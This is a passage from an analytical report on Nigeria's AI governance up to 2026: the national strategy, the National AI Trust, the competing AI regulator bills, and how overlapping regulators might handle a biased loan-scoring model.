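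Izuogu found a similar weakness in the final text. The ministry had aligned its data governance standards with the Act in general terms, but had not explained how the Act's duties apply to the companies involved in an AI system. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic tool that its developer trained on another clinic's patient records. The clinic collected those records to treat its patients, so someone should check whether training a commercial product is compatible with that purpose. Izuogu wanted the strategy to require a documented assessment in such cases and to make clear which organisation is responsible for each stage.

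Babalola was "not particularly against" a new AI regulator, but thought it hard to justify while the NDPC was "cash-starved". He wrote that the ministry and other agencies had not yet given the commission the money that section 19 of the Data Protection Act prescribes. This weakens the ministry's case for proposing another regulator. Oloyede later made the same point about cost in more general terms on The Data Diva.

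Babalola suggested giving the task to NCAIR as a cheaper option than setting up a new institution. But NCAIR would then have to police the companies it was helping to grow, and perhaps the government's own systems too. Funding the NDPC properly looks like a better use of the money, although its powers cover only personal data.

The government does not seem to have answered Babalola directly. Later in 2024, Tijani responded to critics who thought Nigeria's AI plans were premature because of its poor infrastructure. He said that ignoring AI would have "failed our people and the future generation", according to TechCabal's *Nigeria's tech minister Bosun Tijani says AI will transform Nigeria*. This argument supports investing in AI but does not settle who should regulate it or when the NDPC would get its money. The ministry in effect rejected Babalola's alternative by keeping the independent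 regulator in the final text.

### Implementation up to 2026

The ministry has made more progress in promoting AI than in governing it. NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (April 2026) lists a ₦100 million start-up fund set up with Google, more than 120 active start-ups, and a coding event that attracted over 5,000 people. Several of its entries on responsible AI describe work by other organisations, such as the University of Lagos's policy on AI in academic work and a platform by the non-profit FactCheckAfrica. The compilation is the government's own account of its success, and the OECD recorded in the same month that nobody had yet evaluated the strategy.

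The ethics expert group was still only a plan in July 2026, according to Buza and Taha. The independent regulator did not exist either, though bills before the National Assembly would create one. NITDA's guidelines from February 2025 do require federal institutions to get its approval before buying IT systems that use AI and cost ₦10 million or more. NITDA could catch bad government purchases this way, but the rule doesn't apply to private lenders or employers.

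The main new institution is the National AI Trust, which the cabinet had approved by 4 February 2025. OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust* (2025) lists ten AI experts and two ministers as its members, who are to raise resources, provide oversight and guide AI development. The Trust could hardly be the independent regulator that the strategy describes, because two of its members are ministers, and its task of attracting investment might conflict with strict supervision.

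The Trust has also been slow to start. Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust* shows that Tijani presented his vision for it on 12 June 2026, at a meeting hosted by Warwick Business School in London. iAfrica reported that participants were there to help shape its design and governance. The government was therefore still working out how the Trust would operate sixteen months after cabinet approval.

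TechandBiz reports that NITDA's director general, Abdullahi, has described Nigeria as moving from policy to implementation, with guidelines and regulatory frameworks to follow. But in TechCabal's *Why Nigeria's AI future depends on politics, not just policy* (2025), Olagunju, a technology policy specialist, described an AI sector that lacked institutional coherence and political will.

Tijani caused some confusion about whether the strategy needed further approval. In March 2026 he said it was ready for rollout and that he expected final approval from the National Assembly within weeks, according to Techeconomy (2026). But the ministry had published the final text six months earlier, and a strategy doesn't require a legislative vote. He may have been thinking of a related bill, because he also spoke of legal and regulatory backing. Buza and Taha, whose information runs to July 2026, mention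 no such approval and treat the strategy as adopted.

The ministry can therefore probably carry out most of the strategy without the National Assembly, but the regulator would need an Act to give it the power to investigate companies and impose penalties. Without one, it would risk the same doubts about its legitimacy that the Data Protection Bureau faced before 2023.

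## The AI bills and the question of which body should regulate

Since 2021, bills before the National Assembly have proposed an agency, a council, an authority, a commission and NITDA as the AI regulator. None seems to have become law. The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, a government proposal that would make NITDA the regulator, has probably come closest.

### The bills in order

The first of the bills, the Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Research Regulatory Agency Bill of 2021, would have created the agency in its title. According to Adaramola, it did not pass. At the end of 2023, Adegoroye, Oloyede and their colleagues listed it among the abandoned bills they expected to return.

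Two more bills passed first reading in the House of Representatives in 2023. The National AI and Robotics Sciences Bill was mainly about research, judging by its title. Sada Soli, a member from Katsina State, sponsored the Control of Usage of Artificial Intelligence Technology Bill, which had its first reading on 22 November 2023, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria’s AI bill proposes mandatory registration and licensing for developers and users*. The bill would create a National Artificial Intelligence Council. Anyone who develops, imports, distributes or uses an AI system would have to register with the council and get its approval first. TechCabal interprets this as covering businesses but not people who use a chatbot for study or personal work.

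The House received the National AI Regulatory Authority Bill in October 2024. Adaramola writes that in December the legislature consolidated the bills from 2021 to 2024 for second reading. Buza and Taha describe the Authority bill as a merger of four proposals, including one for a National Institute for AI and Robotics Studies, so it presumably contains the combined text. It is unclear how much of Soli's licensing scheme survived. It is a little odd that the merger included the 2021 bill, which had failed in the previous Assembly, but someone may have reintroduced it, as Oloyede and his colleagues had expected.

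More bills followed the merger. A Senate bill from February 2025 would create a National AI Commission as a standalone regulator. The Nigerian AI Bill, which would set rules for developing and using AI, reached the House in October 2025. Both were still before the Assembly in July 2026.

| Introduced | Bill | Body it would create or empower | Furthest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AI and Robotics Research Regulatory Agency Bill | A new research regulatory agency | Lapsed, then apparently merged in December 2024 |
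| 2023 | National AI and Robotics Sciences Bill | Probably a research institute | First reading, then merged |
| November 2023 | Control of Usage of AI Technology Bill | National AI Council | First reading, then merged |
| July 2024 | National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill | NITDA | Third reading, according to a Senate committee chairman in July 2026 |
| October 2024 | National AI Regulatory Authority Bill | National AI Regulatory Authority | Merged with earlier bills for second reading |
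| February 2025 | National AI Commission (Establishment) Bill | National AI Commission | Introduced in the Senate |

### The status of the E-Governance Bill

The E-Governance Bill is mostly about electronic contracts, digital signatures and online public services, with one chapter on AI and other emerging technologies. In January 2026, WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* predicted that the bill would become law by March. Channel Africa's *Nigeria moves closer to adopting binding artificial intelligence law* reported only that the National Assembly would consider it by the end of March.

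The bill missed that date. In July, Senator Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate committee on ICT and cybersecurity, told a summit in Lagos that the bill was in its third reading and would be law "in the next few weeks", according to THISDAYLIVE's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). It had probably not passed by early December 2026, since there seem to be no later reports of a final vote or presidential assent.

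Even the July stage is uncertain. Buza and Taha, whose information runs to the same month, record only the first readings of July 2024. Salisu was better placed to know, but he was also promoting the bill and did not explain how far it had got in the House. Bills that haven't passed when the present Assembly's term ends in June 2027 will normally lapse.

The bill's wording has probably changed too. The National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025) runs to 58 pages and leaves NITDA to define risk classes for AI. Salisu described a 78-page document that already sorts AI systems into "about four or five" categories. He said his committee had amended the bill again in 2026 to match the UN convention on cybercrime. The clauses below come from the 2025 text and may differ in the version the Assembly votes on.

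### What the bill would let NITDA do

The bill's AI chapter applies to "artificial intelligence agents", which means the people and organisations that develop, deploy or operate AI systems, including public bodies and foreign companies, not the software itself. These agents would have to manage risks, explain their systems to the people affected, look for discriminatory results (including indirect bias), keep records for auditors and allow human intervention where a system could seriously affect people's rights. Section 64 adjusts these duties to the system's risk and the organisation's "technical and economic capacity".

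NITDA could demand documents, carry out inspections and require audits. Under section 67 it could also order an organisation to correct a system, or suspend activities involving AI systems that "pose imminent or serious risks". Section 68 would let it order compensation for people who suffer harm, make the organisation account for its profits from the violation, and impose a fine.

The bill sets the maximum fine at ₦10 million or 2% of gross revenue from Nigeria in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. Press reports usually shorten this to ₦10 million or 2% of annual revenue. The 2% figure is the higher one when revenue exceeds ₦500 million, so a bank that earned ₦500 billion in Nigeria could be fined up to ₦10 billion. A start-up with revenue of ₦40 million could be fined up to ₦10 million, a quarter of its revenue. NITDA could fine a small firm much less, but section 68 does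 not require it to consider the firm's size.

WeeTracker also reported that the bill would require annual impact assessments for high-stakes uses of AI. The AI chapter of the 2025 text does not require annual assessments from companies. NITDA could ask for an assessment at any time, and under section 69 the minister would publish a yearly report on AI systems in general.

The bill would not make NITDA independent of the government. Section 82 requires it to follow the minister's general policy directives, and it would need the minister's approval to classify AI systems by risk. NITDA could rewrite the bill's AI principles by regulation, and under section 81 it "may" publish draft rules for comment but does not have to. This falls well short of the independent regulator in the ministry's own AI strategy. NITDA's lack of independence would be awkward when it investigates a government AI system,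 especially one that belongs to the ministry or to NITDA itself.

### A loan refusal and five possible regulators

Suppose a bank's scoring model refuses a shop owner a loan and no employee reviews the decision. The shop owner complains that the model treats people from his part of the country unfairly. Three existing regulators might take an interest, and the bills could add two more.

The NDPC has the clearest powers today. It could make the bank offer a human review, and it could check whether the bank had followed the NDPC's 2025 directive on assessing and testing the model. If the risks remained too high, the bank would have to stop using the model.

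The central bank supervises the bank as a whole, so it could ask how the model affects lending and bad debts. Its most detailed AI rules are its June 2025 standards on automated anti-money-laundering systems. Buza and Taha explain that these require independent validation of AI models every year, including checks for fairness and bias. The standards cover tasks such as fraud detection and transaction monitoring, so they would apply to software that flags the shop owner's payments as suspicious, but apparently not to the model that refused his loan. In February 2026 the central bank proposed further work on responsible AI in finance, which might fill this gap.

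The Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) has a consumer lending regulation that requires responsible lending and ethical debt recovery and lets the commission punish lenders that break the rules, according to Chambers' *Litigation 2026*, a legal guide. A licensed bank could dispute the commission's authority, because the Banks and Other Financial Institutions Act 2020 largely exempts banks' financial products from the competition and consumer protection Act. The commission would have a stronger claim to authority if the shop owner had applied to an unlicensed lending app.

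If the E-Governance Bill passed, NITDA could order an audit of the model, suspend it, fine the bank and award the shop owner compensation. The shop owner would also benefit because the bank would have to show that it had looked for indirect bias, which the NDPC's rules on automated decisions do not require so specifically.

Soli's council would act earlier than the others, because the bank would need its approval before using the model. Since finance counts as high-risk, the model's developer would also have to assess the model's impact and disclose its data sources and algorithm design. The bank would have to tell the shop owner that it had used AI and give him an explanation or a way to contest the refusal. He could also complain to the council, which could compel compensation. The proposed National AI Commission might make similar demands, since it too would be a standalone regulator.

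The bank could probably handle most of the repeated paperwork by sending one thorough assessment to every regulator. Conflicting demands would be harder to handle. NITDA might require the bank to check for bias against an ethnic group, and the bank may need to know its customers' ethnicity to do so. The NDPC might object because ethnicity is sensitive data. Or NITDA might suspend the model at once, while the central bank might prefer to keep it running until the bank had tested a replacement, so that lending did not stop.

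The bank could also, in theory, have to pay fines to both the NDPC and NITDA for what is essentially one fault. The Data Protection Act already allows fines of up to ₦10 million or 2% of annual revenue, whichever is higher, for the larger organisations that handle personal data.

The AI chapter has few provisions for settling such conflicts. It requires organisations to cooperate with both NITDA and the NDPC, and NITDA to work with sector regulators on sandboxes. But it doesn't determine who would lead an investigation or whose order would prevail, so the courts might have to decide. Chambers already expects that, as Nigeria enforces its data protection law, companies will ask judges which regulator has primacy in a sector and whether parallel proceedings violate due process.

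Parliament also keeps proposing changes to the list of regulators. On 10 November 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let the central bank designate large financial technology companies as systemically important and supervise them more closely, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). A separate House bill from June 2025 would create a commission for the same industry. If both became law, lending apps could gain another regulator before Nigeria has one for AI.

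### What Oloyede and his colleagues have said

Oloyede appears to have commented on these bills only in the yearly predictions about data protection law that he writes with colleagues. Because these are forecasts, they show more about what the writers expected than about what they wanted.

In their predictions for 2022, Ojedokun and Oloyede touch on regulatory overlap but do not mention the 2021 AI bill. They thought sector regulators would probably issue more rules, adding to those organisations already had to comply with. They also expected an amendment to NITDA's founding Act that would give it more power over digital services and data. They expected the consumer protection commission, the central bank and NITDA to coordinate their action on abusive digital lenders.

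The following year's review by Tsebee and colleagues, which Oloyede co-wrote, gives more examples of coordination between regulators. The consumer protection commission had set up a task force on digital lending with five other agencies in 2021. In 2022 it signed an agreement with the data protection bureau, and the two created a joint enforcement desk. The commission also suspended some lenders that year and asked app stores to remove their apps. The writers expected more cooperation of this kind. These examples didn't involve AI, but they show that Nigerian regulators can work together on a problem without a new body to lead them.

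Oloyede and his co-authors became less confident about AI legislation. For 2024, they had forecast significant progress on the two 2023 House bills. In *Legislative Predictions for Data Protection and Privacy in Nigeria, 2025* (Tsebee, Adaramola and colleagues), Oloyede and his three fellow contributors called it "uncertain" whether the AI bills would ever become law, although they noted that the speaker of the House had called for an AI law. They also thought the government might create an AI regulator or make regulating AI part of NCAIR's role, but did not say which they preferred.

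Adaramola's analysis for the IAPP covers the E-Governance Bill and a 2025 bill on "digital sovereignty", which would require foreign digital companies to store Nigerian users' data in Nigeria. Adaramola concludes that NITDA would lead on AI under both bills, with the NDPC closely involved, but takes no position on whether NITDA is the right choice. Most of the analysis is advice to companies on how to prepare.

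It does identify a clear conflict between the digital sovereignty bill, which would require NITDA's approval for every transfer of data abroad, and the Data Protection Act, which allows transfers on several grounds without a regulator's prior approval. Adaramola thinks privacy professionals can manage this by examining the purpose of each transfer and getting approval where required. That may work for a company with good lawyers, but the company would still have to deal with two laws and two regulators for the same transfer.

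Tech Hive Advisory, as a firm, is more critical. *Nigeria*, its review of 2025, describes the year's digital bills as often creating "a complex web of overlapping requirements". This is the closest the firm comes to a general judgement on the problem, but it covers much more than AI and should not be taken as Oloyede's personal view. His own comments on overlap are about other matters, such as the cost of new authorities in general and the risk of disputes between regulators in Angola.

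### The dispute over a central regulator

John Wambugu, a creative and digital industries executive, has argued most directly for a central body. Responding to the proposed AI council in TechCabal's *Nigeria’s AI bill puts control first, but at what cost to innovation?*, he called such a body "essential for trust, coordination and standard-setting". He also thought that audits and transparency rules would help the public trust AI.

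The loan example partly supports this. A bank would know whose rules to follow, and a customer would know where to complain. One body could also employ a few specialists who understand credit models, whereas five regulators would compete to hire them. Legal certainty is probably the best of these arguments, given the court cases that Chambers expects. But a new council would provide certainty only if the law also specified when existing regulators should defer to it. TechCabal found that Soli's bill does not even specify whether the council would sit under the NDPC, NITDA or neither.

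Without such a rule, a central body could make duplication worse. An AI executive whom TechCabal did not name feared that the council would overlap with NITDA, the NDPC, the telecommunications regulator and the central bank. WeeTracker's *Confusion & Controversy Trail Nigeria's Rush Of Laws On AI, EV & Fintech* similarly warned of a clash between the AI bill and NITDA. This objection seems right.

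Other critics worry more about cost. Anda Usman, who runs the African data repository Datum Africa, said Nigeria risked repeating its mistakes with over-regulation of financial technology and "excessive government agencies". Alex Tsado, founder of the organisation Alliance4AI, feared that the rules would leave the country dependent on foreign AI. Licences could involve fees, outside audits and continuous monitoring. Google and Meta already prepare similar documents for regulators elsewhere, but a university laboratory or a three-person start-up has no compliance team. Wambugu partly agreed and wanted lighter licensing for start-ups.

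Usman also argued that the United States leads in AI because it regulates less than the European Union. This is weak evidence, since the United States also has far more investment and computing power. The point about fixed costs is much stronger and doesn't depend on that comparison. TechCabal's complaint that the bill does nothing to support local developers is harder to judge, because its other article describes clauses encouraging training, research and university partnerships. The bill may well promise support without funding it.

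Tsado proposed leaving academic and pre-commercial local projects unregulated and applying strict safety and tax rules to large foreign models. The exemption for research makes sense, but there is less reason to treat local and foreign products differently once people rely on them, because a Nigerian bank can treat a customer just as unfairly with its own model as with an imported one.

Critics also object to how much discretion a single regulator would have. Under Soli's bill, the council could decide what counts as high-risk, set licence terms and restrict systems it considered contrary to the national interest. TechCabal warned that officials could use this last power to censor online tools. It also noted that the bill has no separate category for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that developers use to build other products, so regulators would have to classify them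 case by case. Tsado said that requiring permission to innovate makes innovation fragile.

The E-Governance Bill avoids some of these problems. Its AI chapter has no general licensing requirement and gives Nigerian start-ups and smaller firms priority in the sandboxes. NITDA already exists, so the government would not need to create a new institution, but it would still need to hire auditors and investigators. The concern about discretion remains, because NITDA could write the rules, investigate breaches and set the penalties while taking directions from the minister.

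A sensible compromise would give one existing body the lead on AI standards but leave cases to the regulator that already supervises the organisation. Regulators would have a legal duty to share evidence and would be banned from fining the same fault twice. The bill already makes NITDA consult sector regulators about sandboxes, and extending that duty to investigations would be a fairly small change.

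In March 2024, Tsebee and Oloyede argued for using existing law first. Their argument counts against a new council or commission, at least until the government has shown what current regulators cannot do. It fits better with the Senate's financial technology bill, which amends an existing Act and strengthens an existing regulator. It gives less guidance on the E-Governance Bill, which relies on an existing agency but adds a new set of duties for AI. It also does not settle which regulator should act first when the NDPC, the central bank and the consumer protection commission all have some claim to oversee the same loan decision.
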